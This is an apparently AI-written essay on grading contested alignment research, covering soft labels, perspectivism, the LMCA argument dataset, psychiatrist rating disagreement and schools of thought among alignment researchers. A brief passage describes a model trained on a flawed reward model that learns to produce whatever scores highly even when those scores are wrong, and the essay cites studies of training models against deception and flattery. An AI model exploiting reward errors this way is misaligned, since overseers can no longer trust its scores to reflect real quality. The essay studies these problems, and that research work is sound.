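# Grading contested alignment research with labels that keep expert disagreement

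## Why a grader of alignment research must deal with disagreement

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to check whether they do. Some of it is experimental, such as training a language model in a new way and measuring whether it deceives its users less often. Some is closer to philosophy, such as trying to define what it means for a program to have a goal. Much of the concern is about systems that do not exist yet, especially superintelligent AI, which would be more capable than any human and whose mistakes or hidden aims people might be unable to correct.

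Developers want AI systems to do a growing share of alignment research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives the usual reason in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Making superintelligence safe may take a great deal of work in very little time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI helps developers build more capable systems faster while safety work still depends on people, the safety work falls behind. AI systems are already doing some of this research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to counter ten failures, including deception and flattery, and compared the results with those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours for the same benchmarks.

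Benchmarks could score that work. For much other research, somebody has to read the result and judge whether it is good, and developers would like AI to do more of that research too. A grader is a model that reads a piece of research or an argument and outputs a judgment of its quality. Carlsmith points out that much depends on this step, because developers can train a research agent directly on the judgments. Even without such training, they can use the judgments to keep the changes that improve the work and drop the rest.

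### How a grader learns from human labels

A grader usually starts out as a general language model. Researchers give it pieces of work that people have already rated, let it predict each rating, and adjust its internal parameters so that the next prediction comes closer. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers did this with Qwen 3.6-27B and an expert's ratings of critiques, each critique aimed at an argument in a field such as philosophy or AI safety strategy. The model assigns a probability p(k) to every digit k from 0 to 9. The training target is a bell-shaped distribution q(k) around the expert's rating r, with a width σ:

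q(k) ∝ exp(−(k − r)² / 2σ²)

Training lowers the cross-entropy −Σ q(k) log p(k), which is lowest when p matches q, and the final grade is the average Σ k·p(k). On critiques outside the training set, this method closed about half of the gap in ranking error between the untrained Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Most of the gain came from weak critiques. In one test, the untrained model scored 29% of the worthless AI-written critiques at least 0.9 out of 1, and the trained model scored none of them that high.

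When developers use a grader's scores to train another model, the grader becomes a reward model. The second model learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, even when those scores are wrong. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write experiment plans for alignment projects. Haiku also served as the reward model, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for a human expert. Opus's scores for the plans rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred training steps. At its best point, this training achieved only 39% of the improvement that came from training directly on Opus's scores. A reward model that favors one side of a dispute between experts would presumably pass that preference on in the same way to every model trained on its scores.

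The ratings often come from several people, so someone has to decide what to do when they differ. The common practice is to keep only the most common answer, called the majority label, or to average the ratings if they are numerical. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) call this habit of discarding the other answers a "consensus trap". A soft label records how the raters split. If four of six raters call a comment hateful, the target is 0.67 for hateful and 0.33 for not hateful. The training procedure works with either kind of label.

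### Where experts cannot check the answer

For some research the choice of label hardly matters, because the raters agree or a test will soon show who was right. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. In the easiest cases a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, shows whether things got better. In what he calls normal science, experiments and data constrain the interpretation. He includes mathematics here because people check proofs reliably. Conceptual research can't be checked in any of these ways. People evaluate it by thinking and arguing, and no later result shows who was right. Inventive work doesn't count as conceptual in this sense if people can test it, so relativity is excluded even though it was a conceptual breakthrough.

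Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about grading experimental alignment research, but much less so about grading threat models, overall safety strategies and proposals that nobody can test yet, because humanity has a weak record of settling such questions. He cites a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, that people had argued for ten years over whether to believe him or another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, and could not work out who was right. If the goal is an AI as good as the top human experts, Carlsmith asks, "according to who?" He also notes that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as good work, even though they agree on few answers. Similar agreement among alignment researchers would help a grader, which has to judge the quality of the work but need not settle the question.

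The best available measurement in AI safety is less encouraging. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten safety researchers to rate AI-written proposals for experimental projects. Before any discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Carlsmith thinks experimental work is the easier kind to judge. But the raters were few, some had only six months of experience, and a proposal has no results to examine yet. All the proposals also came from the same AI pipeline, so they may have differed little in quality.

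Human labels can contain shared errors as well as disagreement. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria and answers on which experts reliably agree, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which reasonable experts may differ. Fuzziness alone is not much of a problem, because people can often judge well without explicit criteria. Few could specify exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, yet they recognise one easily. Problems arise with what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where criteria are missing and human judgment is also systematically flawed.

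Two such tasks are central to alignment research. Researchers cannot safely release a dangerous system to see what it does, so they measure substitutes, such as answers on an honesty test, and must judge how well these reflect the system's real behaviour. They must also combine many studies whose errors may be correlated. Ten papers may each give evidence that a new model is safe, but if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, a flaw in that theory could make them all wrong. Later experiments have tended to catch such errors in physics, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment, an over-optimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

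Human approval therefore does not show that a piece of research is correct, and keeping the raters' answers separate does not change that. If all the raters share a blind spot, a soft label records their mistake just as a majority label does. Keeping the answers separate helps only when some of the experts see a flaw that an average would hide.

### How perspectivism arose

The practice of keeping disagreement in the data comes from language annotation, which means tagging texts so that programs can learn from them. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked people which relation a medical sentence expresses between two terms. One sentence links a contrast agent to a disease in patients with kidney failure. Some annotators read the link as "cause" and others as "side effect", and both readings looked reasonable. Nobody disagreed about a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line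 treatment for typhus. The amount of disagreement was therefore informative about the sentence. However, a worker who kept disagreeing with the crowd counted as low quality only if no other worker agreed with them. Dissenters who agree with each other are close to a school of thought, a group of researchers whose shared assumptions lead them to judge many works alike.

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) gave the approach its name, perspectivism, the view that differences between raters can be informative and should stay in the data. In the weak form, researchers collect many labels and then reduce them to one, while in the strong form they keep all the labels through training and testing. Cabitza and colleagues recommend perspectivism for medicine as well as for matters of taste, and they cite a study in which 13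 radiologists diagnosed 427 images. No radiologist agreed with the majority in more than 89% of cases, so a program trained on the majority label would have learned a set of opinions that no one on the panel held.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) separates errors, such as slips of attention, from plausible variation, and notes that telling the two apart is hard and that researchers have largely neglected the problem. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) points out that agreement between raters was the usual check against careless or dishonest work, so anyone who gives it up needs another check. Even so, *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, found that the field has shifted from estimating one hidden true label towards predicting the whole distribution of answers, or the answers of particular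 people and groups.

Whether to keep disagreement depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of annotation. Descriptive annotation invites personal judgment in order to record differing views, while prescriptive annotation tells everyone to apply one standard. Röttger and colleagues gave 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators and measured agreement by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

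| Instruction | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

So the detailed guidelines produced the agreement, and asking about criteria alone had no effect. A company that has to enforce a content policy wants this kind of agreement. But the guidelines did not show that the standard was right, and Aroyo and Welty had already complained that strict instructions end up "perfuming the agreement scores". If a laboratory told its raters to treat every result on current models as evidence about future ones, agreement on alignment papers would probably rise, but we would know no more about whether such results carry over.

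### The main doubt

Perspectivism is easiest to defend for questions like toxicity. Röttger and colleagues hold that there is no single objective truth about what is hateful, and if that is right, using a majority label discards legitimate answers. But many research questions have a right answer. Whether a training method that reduces deception in today's models will also reduce it in far more capable ones does not depend on how many researchers think it will.

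Aroyo and Welty would resist this, since they base their theory on the claim that truth outside mathematics is relative and has most to do with consensus. That seems too strong for science. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely but wrongly accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether. Plank is more careful, and prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. But the views in a dispute over a research claim very often cannot all hold.

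Reporting a spread of verdicts on alignment research therefore needs a different justification from the one that works for toxicity. A natural justification is that nobody can yet run the experiment that would settle the disagreement, and anyone who has to act on the paper before then is better off knowing which assumption the verdict depends on. The radiologists are in a similar position, since a diagnosis is right or wrong whatever the panel thinks.

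This doubt applies to some disputes more than others. Baig and colleagues used transcripts of their raters' discussions to trace 23% of disagreements to different empirical expectations, such as whether a technique will generalise. Another 21% came from different views on how to weigh or combine a proposal's importance, tractability and novelty. Later evidence may show which empirical expectations were right, but it is much less clear that there is a correct weight for novelty.

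### One divided paper and three designs

In an invented example, six researchers rate a paper showing that a training method reduces deception in current models. The scale runs from 0 to 9. Three of the researchers think such evidence carries over to far more capable systems, and they give 8, 7 and 8. The other three think it does not, and they give 3, 2 and 3. The mean is 5.2, a score nobody gave. A vote doesn't produce a single score either, because 8 and 3 tie with two votes each. The researchers within each group nearly agree, so 6.25 of the ratings' total variance of 6.47 comes from the distance between the two groups' means, 7.7 and 2.7.

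A grader could report one score, here 5.2. It could report an anonymous spread, giving a predicted distribution of verdicts without saying who holds which: a third of the raters at 8, a third at 3, and a sixth each at 7 and 2. Or it could report a verdict for each school, about 7.7 for the researchers who expect the evidence to carry over and 2.7 for the sceptics. Two more invented papers, rated by the same six people, show how these three reports differ.

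| Paper | Ratings (carry-over school; sceptics) | One score | Anonymous spread | Verdicts by school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception paper | 8, 7, 8; 3, 2, 3 | 5.2 | Peaks at 8 and 3 | 7.7 and 2.7 |
| Mediocre paper | 5, 5, 5; 5, 5, 6 | 5.2 | Peak at 5 | 5.0 and 5.3 |
| Confusing paper | 8, 3, 2; 7, 8, 3 | 5.2 | Peaks at 8 and 3 | 4.3 and 6.0 |

A single score makes the three papers look the same. The spread of anonymous scores distinguishes the mediocre paper from the other two, but it is identical for the deception paper and the confusing one, which a reader should treat very differently. The raters may well agree on the confusing paper once it is rewritten, but rewriting won't help the deception paper, because its score depends on whether evidence from current models generalizes. Reporting verdicts by school shows this difference, but someone has to identify the schools, and enough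 members of each have to rate the same work. With only three raters per school, a gap like the one between 4.3 and 6.0 could easily be chance.

### What published graders give

A limited search in December 2026 found no published grader of alignment research that gives a separate verdict for each school of thought. The closest ones are trained on or tested against a single verdict. Ye and Benton's reward model learns from one AI system acting as the expert. Baig and colleagues test models on 92 pairs of proposals, with the preferred proposal in each pair chosen by one confident rater. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the rater 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. Their selection rules favour pairs on which researchers tend to agree, so the test leaves out much of the contested work.

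The model in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* outputs a distribution over the scores from 0 to 9, but this distribution doesn't show how experts disagree, even anonymously. The model is trained to match a bell curve around one expert's rating, and the curve's width is a training choice that doesn't depend on any other expert's opinion. The ratings come from LMCA, the dataset that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) present in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. According to Anthropic, one researcher rated nearly all the arguments in it. For toxic comments, a method called jury learning already predicts how groups with specified characteristics would vote. Alignment research may therefore need new data more than a new method. The data would be ratings of the same work by enough researchers whose schools of thought are known.

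## Collecting ratings and finding which disagreements last

Anyone collecting ratings first has to decide what to ask. The invented paper on training against deception raises at least three questions. The first is whether a particular claim in it is correct, such as the claim that the trained model deceived its users less often than the untrained one. The second is how strong the paper's argument is, given what it sets out to show and what other researchers have already said. The third is how promising the whole line of research is. If raters answer with a single number, they combine all three, and a reader who sees an 8 and a 3 cannot tell which question the raters disagreed about.

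Agreement is likely to be highest on claims, lower on arguments and lowest on research directions, because each judgment includes the one before it and adds something harder to check. A rater can check the claim about the trained model by looking at the data. To judge the argument, the rater must also decide what the paper is trying to establish and how much evidence is enough. Judging the research direction means doing this for many papers and predicting what later experiments will find and which problems will matter most. The near-chance agreement that Baig and colleagues measured was on judgments of research directions, since their raters compared proposals for future projects.

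The ordering holds only for claims that somebody can check. Researchers probably disagree more about an uncheckable claim, such as "This training will still work on superintelligent systems", than about any single argument for it. LMCA's design relies on this difference. Like Carlsmith, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* points to philosophy, where both sides of an unsettled debate often accept the same arguments as important. Context also helps in judging an argument. The objection that utilitarianism breaks down when utilities are infinite is sensible, but nearly irrelevant if the author has limited the theory to finite cases.

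Most existing ratings of arguments are of little use for finding schools. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, reviewed 103 datasets on the quality of arguments. Agreement between raters was generally moderate, and the datasets' creators usually attributed this to the task being subjective. Only 24 of the datasets keep the individual ratings, 45 have no information about who the raters were, and only five record which side of the issue the raters were on. The creators of three datasets removed raters who disagreed too often with the others.

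### How LMCA collects ratings

LMCA consists of position texts, critiques that try to refute them, and expert ratings of the critiques. The first version had 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, on topics such as decision theory, ethics, politics and AI safety. Most positions came from books, magazines, blogs and online forums. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. To find difficult critiques, the team had models write many of them, used AI judges to rate them, and picked from those the judges disagreed on.

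Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the attacked claims were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument |
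| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Centrality c and strength s are defined so that someone who fully believed the position should lower their confidence from 1 to 1 − c·s after reading the critique. Raters often cannot tell how much of the effect comes from centrality and how much from strength. For example, the objection that a voting system violates some unimportant criterion could be read as a weak attack on the whole system or a strong attack on a minor feature. The team therefore compares only the product c·s.

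One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique between 0 and 0.05 overall, because a report of what someone believes is an ordinary factual statement. Another critique is that the second premise contains the hidden moral claim, and the same raters gave it between 0.95 and 1. They could agree on these scores without agreeing on whether anyone can ever derive an "ought" from an "is".

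For short texts, a rating takes about 5 to 15 minutes. Raters do not see each other's first ratings. The interface hides each critique's source, although raters can often tell when a language model wrote it. When two ratings differ widely, the raters discuss them. A rater who has overlooked something can add a new rating with an explanation, and the original stays in the data.

### What discussion changed

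To find out how well experts agree, the team randomly selected 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated 43, and a sixth rated 23. They then discussed their ratings for 7 to 8 hours over two meetings, and for some more time in writing. They were instructed to change a rating only for reasons that concerned the critique itself, not merely because others disagreed.

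The team measured the distance between two ratings of a critique with a weighted loss, where Δ stands for the absolute difference on a dimension:

loss = 0.5 Δoverall + 0.2 Δ(c·s) + 0.1 Δclarity + 0.1 Δcorrectness + 0.05 Δdead weight + 0.05 Δsingle issue

If the human reference rating for clarity is below 0.5, only the overall and clarity scores count, and each gets half the weight. The table shows the distance from the average of the final ratings. Ranges run from the closest rater to the most distant.

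| Ratings compared with the final average | Whole test set | Critiques that everyone rated |
|---|---|---|
| Raters before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Raters after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
| GPT-5, the best model at the time | 0.169 | 0.153 |

These figures slightly overstate how well the humans did, because the final average includes each rater's own final rating. A human rater also did better than GPT-5 in a comparison without that problem. On 209 critiques that the two most active raters had both scored, one rater's loss against the other's first ratings was 0.139, and GPT-5's was 0.208.

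Some of the improvement came before any discussion. Emery Cooper, the main rater, rechecked most of her ratings before the meetings, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. All the raters ended up between 0.058 and 0.069, so most of her movement came from rechecking. She could also see AI judges' ratings while rechecking, but she felt that they helped much less than the rechecking itself.

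The large differences that remained before discussion mostly came from different readings of the position or the critique, and different views on how much detail a refutation needs. A vague critique may point towards a good objection without quite making it, and raters differ on how much credit it deserves. Raters also differed on what to take as known. For example, one critique relies on the view that an act can only be wrong if it harms some particular person. Many people find this intuitive, but philosophers have raised strong objections to it, and a rater who has those objections in mind will score the critique lower. Disagreements about correctness were often the easiest to resolve, because someone had misjudged what share of the statements was true.

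Discussion brought the vast majority of large disagreements down to a difference of at most 0.3. In one case the raters largely agreed on the strength of a critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was right. Three disagreements stayed large:

- In one, the raters read the text differently and kept finding each other's reading implausible.
- Another concerned a critique of the view that only interference by other people can make someone unfree. The critique compares a person born without legs to one whose government removed them at birth, and suggests that both are equally unfree to walk. The overall ratings were 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, depending on how compelling the raters found the comparison.
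- The last concerned a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households. The critique appeals to people's right to choose where they live. Raters disagreed about whether the proposal had already taken this obvious cost into account, and their overall ratings were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70.

In the first set of scores, one rater disagreed with the rest, and in the second, the scores are spread evenly, so neither looks like a split between two schools of thought. The rater who gave the highest score to the comparison of the two people without legs also gave the lowest score to the critique about relocation, so no rater was simply harsher than the others. These disagreements lasted, but they seem to come from individual readings and intuitions.

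This is limited evidence about alignment research as a whole. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and most of the other raters were her co-authors, who had worked on the same rubric. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* warns that other raters might have produced different results. The raters may also belong to much the same school of thought. If so, the test measured agreement within one school and was unlikely to find a split between schools.

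The dataset has since grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques. There are only 679 more ratings than critiques, so at least 782 critiques must have only one rating. More than half of the critiques therefore provide no information about disagreement.

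Models are currently scored by the correlation between their overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, the creators estimate that even an ideal grader would get only about 85. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues reported that the best models were still well below this, and loosely predicted that they would approach it in about a year. Claude Opus 5 led their index with 73.6. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and two other reasoning benchmarks make up 20% each. Even with perfect scores on those two, Opus 5 would need about 56 on LMCA to reach its total, so its LMCA score is between about 56 and 85.

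The ceiling of 85 is calculated as if differences between raters were noise. If some of those differences are predictable, a grader given the rater's identity could do better than one that predicts the average rating.

### Three psychiatrists who did not agree

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with mental health problems and had four language models answer each one. Three certified psychiatrists rated the 360 responses on eight factors, using a scale from 1 to 5 with detailed descriptions. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the scales and practising on examples together.

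The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation (ICC), an estimate of how much of the variance V in the ratings comes from differences between the responses:

ICC = V(responses) / (V(responses) + V(raters) + V(rest))

V(raters) captures how strict or lenient each rater is in general. V(rest) contains everything else, including slips and disagreements about particular responses. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor. Jafari and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled among the responses. An alpha of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means the raters disagree more than they would by chance.

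| Factor | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

The experts agreed least on how clearly a response stated the limits of what an AI can do. When Expert A gave a response a 4 on this factor, Expert C gave it a 2 in 163 of 170 cases. But Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of all 360 responses, so we would expect about 157 such cases even if the two experts' ratings were unrelated. The negative alpha could also reflect a difference in the experts' overall rating levels rather than a clash over particular responses. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2,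 alpha would be close to −1, although neither had distinguished between any two responses.

In interviews afterwards, the experts explained the 2s. Expert C gave a high grade only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional, and few responses did. Expert A was satisfied if a response didn't pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help. So the experts agreed on what the responses contained but applied different standards, and each could explain why.

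Jafari and colleagues found that each expert's ratings reflected a broader outlook. Expert A put safety first and asked whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the user would stay engaged and seek help, since a safe but cold answer may drive people away. Expert C stressed cultural context and that an AI has almost no information about who is reading. Their average ratings were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64.

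These outlooks resemble schools of thought, but the evidence for that is thin. There was only one expert per outlook, so a school of thought would look the same as a personal habit. The interviews took place after the ratings, and people can usually give a coherent account of what they have already done. Each expert rated each response only once, so we don't know how consistent their own ratings would have been. It is also unclear what the scores mean on two factors. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every factor, but later take Expert C's high scores for harm to mean that this expert saw more danger than the others.

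The ICC can also be low because most responses are of similar quality, which makes V(responses) small, so even modest disagreement lowers the ICC. The average deviation between the raters was only about half a point on the five-point scale, ranging from 0.46 for responses about ADHD to 0.60 for those about suicide or hallucinations. The low ICC for correctness therefore does not refute the idea that people agree more easily on whether claims are true.

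### Which case alignment research resembles

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped their experts, because the experts had already practised together and understood the rubric well enough, but differed in their clinical philosophy. There may also be no correct answer for discussion to reveal. In that case, pressing the experts to agree could produce group conformity, and their ratings would no longer measure independent judgment. These concerns are reasonable, but the study did not test them, because the experts never discussed their disagreements after rating. The LMCA raters did discuss theirs, and most of their large disagreements shrank.

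People who build safety benchmarks also disagree about how to treat low agreement between raters. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Some saw low agreement as a defect that a good benchmark has to overcome. One of these, who worked on mental health, had organised repeated training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of annotation to raise agreement. Others thought that low agreement reflects real differences in what people consider safe. Developers often exclude borderline items by requiring a minimum level of agreement, which would remove the works that a grader of contested research has to handle.

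Alignment research is closer in subject matter to LMCA, which includes arguments about AI safety. But the LMCA raters were mostly close colleagues, whereas the psychiatrists were selected to differ in specialty and theoretical orientation. Anyone looking for schools of thought among alignment researchers would have to select raters for similar differences, and should expect less agreement than the LMCA team found.

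The evidence is thin, but the most likely outcome is a mixture. Researchers from different schools can probably agree, after some discussion, on whether an objection to a paper works, but they may behave more like Expert C when they judge how much the paper matters. A researcher who thinks that experiments on current models reveal nothing about superintelligent ones could give almost every experimental paper a 2. Those ratings would be consistent and well reasoned, but a grader could learn almost nothing from them about how the papers differ.

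A conditional question would help here. Raters could first score the paper on the assumption that its results carry over to more capable systems, then say how likely they think that is. A sceptic could then give the experiment a 7 and the assumption a 10% chance of being true. The psychiatrists could also have judged separately whether a response reminds the user that it comes from an AI, which anyone can check, and how much the reminder matters.

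### Raters who disagree with themselves

Before attributing a difference between two people's ratings to their schools of thought, researchers should know how much one person's ratings change between occasions. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time.

Experts can be inconsistent with themselves too. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its role in the plot, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times, with five weeks to ten months between rounds. The rounds agreed fairly well on where segments begin, with a Cohen's kappa (the version of kappa for two sets of labels) between 0.47 and 0.73. For the labels, kappa was only 0.17 to 0.29, although the expert had designed them.

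*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports kappas of 0.31 to 0.41 among four people who judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. These figures can't be compared directly with Shvets's, because the tasks are too different and Shvets studied a single reader. Still, two raters who hold the same views could show low agreement because they apply those views unevenly.

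Raters can also differ consistently because of their rating habits rather than their opinions of the work. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, one of the four annotators chose "neutral" more often than the others, and another was the quickest to see contradictions. An alignment researcher who gives everybody low marks has a similar habit. A grader could learn to predict those low marks without learning which assumptions the researcher holds.

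### A procedure for sorting the disagreements

Xu and Jurgens divide the sources of disagreement into the material, the task and the annotator, and separate systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. Plank adds that several answers may be correct. For alignment papers, the following signs could help tell the sources apart.

| Source of the difference | How it would show up |
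|---|---|
| Slip or changing mood | The rater gives a different score on a second reading |
| Unclear paper | The written reasons describe different claims, and discussion closes the gap |
| Unclear question | The reasons mention the same facts but answer different questions |
| General strictness | One rater scores nearly every work lower than the others do |
| Different assumptions | The same people take the same sides on many works, and discussion does not move them |

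To see these signs, the organisers need several researchers from each suspected school, all rating the same works. The first ratings have to be independent, because seeing a respected colleague's score influences a rater's own. Hiding the authors' names is also sensible, although in a small field many raters will recognise the work.

Each rater should then score some of the works again after several weeks, without seeing their earlier scores. If a researcher's own scores for a paper typically differ by two points, a two-point gap between two researchers needs no further explanation. Repeat ratings take a lot of time, since reading an alignment paper properly takes far longer than the few minutes needed for a short LMCA critique. But a sample of the works is enough to estimate how much each rater's scores vary.

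Raters should write down their reasons for each score and the assumption it most depends on. Two researchers may both give a paper a 3, one because the control group is badly chosen and the other because no experiment on current models would be convincing. Only the second reason suggests which school of thought the rater belongs to. Reasons may also be steadier than scores. In the Sumerian myths, the expert kept most of the boundaries but changed the labels, and a researcher who rereads a paper may likewise find the same flaws but weigh them differently. Jafari and colleagues also recommend asking experts to state their general outlook before they start rating.

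Discussion comes after these steps and should concentrate on the large gaps between ratings. The LMCA meetings took roughly nine minutes per critique, with several experts present, and a full paper would need more time. The LMCA rule that raters change a score only for a reason about the work gives some protection against conformity, and having them enter their final scores privately would give more. The organisers must also keep the original ratings, since otherwise nobody can later tell whether a rater was persuaded or gave in. Any disagreement that remains after discussion may be lasting, but it still needs to be checked for structure.

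### One true label plus error

A large family of methods makes the opposite assumption and explains all disagreement as error. Xu and Jurgens trace it back to a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. In this model, every work i has one true label z, which nobody observes. Every rater j has a table of error rates, a_j, which contains for example the probability that the rater will call a good paper weak. The method looks for the error rates that make the observed answers y_ij most probable:

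maximise Σ_i log Σ_z p(z) Π_j p(y_ij | z, a_j)

A program can start by treating the majority label as the truth and comparing each rater's answers with it to estimate that rater's error rates. It then uses the error rates to recalculate the probable true labels, giving more weight to reliable raters, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

This approach is often sensible for the first of the three questions about a paper. A proof either has a gap or doesn't, so ratings from someone who regularly misses gaps should count for less. The model can also do better than a vote, because careful raters may outweigh a larger number of careless ones.

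The model can go badly wrong when the raters belong to different schools. Suppose six researchers classify 20 papers as good or weak. Four think evidence from current AI systems carries over to future ones, two are sceptical, and the two groups give opposite verdicts on every paper. The model will treat the majority's verdicts as correct and estimate that the sceptics are always wrong. If only the two sceptics then rate a new paper and both call it weak, the model will classify it as good. Real schools agree on many papers, so the effect would be milder, but the model would still rate the sceptics as unreliable and give their verdicts less weight, even on papers where it doesn't matter whether the evidence carries over.

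The product over j in the formula assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is known. That assumption fails here because members of a school depart from the supposed truth together. Researchers can check for this by fitting the model and looking for raters whose remaining "errors" coincide. If they find such raters, the errors are not independent, but researchers still can't tell who is right, because a shared insight would produce the same pattern as a shared blind spot.

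### How much six ratings can prove

Splitting the variance of numerical ratings into variance between schools and variance within them gives a simple first look at the structure of the disagreement. For the invented deception paper, each school's mean is 2.5 points from the overall mean, so 2.5² = 6.25 of the total variance of 6.47 is between schools and the other 0.22 is within them.

The confusing paper has the same six scores, so its total variance is the same, but its school means are only 0.83 away from the overall mean. Of that variance, 0.69 lies between the schools and 5.78 lies within them.

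| Paper | Between schools | Within schools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception paper | 6.25 | 0.22 | 6.47 |
| Confusing paper | 0.69 | 5.78 | 6.47 |

This calculation is informative only if the raters were assigned to schools before anyone looked at the scores. Otherwise one could put the confusing paper's three highest scores in one group and its three lowest in another, and get 6.25 for that paper too. Even with six scores drawn at random from a bell curve, this sorting would on average place more than half of the variance between the two "schools".

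Fixing the schools in advance solves that problem, but six ratings are still very few. There are only ten ways to divide six people into two groups of three, so if the schools had nothing to do with the scores, a random division would produce the complete split on the deception paper one time in ten. One paper is also not enough to tell whether the sceptics' low scores reflect their school's view or whether those three people give low scores to everything.

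Collecting ratings on more papers helps account for differences in raters' strictness. Researchers can subtract each rater's average score and each paper's average score, then check whether the same people still score above or below the rest on the same kinds of papers. Methods that group raters without using their schools as input detect such patterns. But however many papers the same six researchers rate, there are only ten ways to divide them into two schools of three, so a test that shuffles raters between the schools can never give a probability below one in ten. With five researchers in each school, there are 126 ways, and a complete split would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

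## Identifying schools of thought among alignment researchers

Assigning raters to schools before looking at their scores requires knowing which schools exist. Alignment researchers disagree, but they form schools only if the same people consistently take the same side on many different works. Opinion surveys give some hints about whether they do, and public arguments between researchers give better ones, but neither settles the question.

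### What surveys of the field found

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported the answers of about 125 alignment researchers in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. All three work for AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, and they recruited nearly all respondents by posting on LessWrong, an online forum popular in the field. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale, once for their own view and once for what they thought the community believed.

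The most popular research directions were evaluations, which test how models behave, and interpretability, which studies their internal workings. Theoretical work came last. Most respondents thought the field was not on track to solve alignment, and more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. They predicted the ranking of research directions well but wrongly believed that most of their colleagues expected AI to match people across a wide range of tasks (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) within five years.

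A ranking of averages cannot show whether researchers fall into schools of thought. It would look the same whether everyone slightly preferred interpretability to theory or a large group cared only about interpretability and a small one only about theory. Berg and colleagues did not group respondents by their opinions, but they published the anonymised answers, so others could group them.

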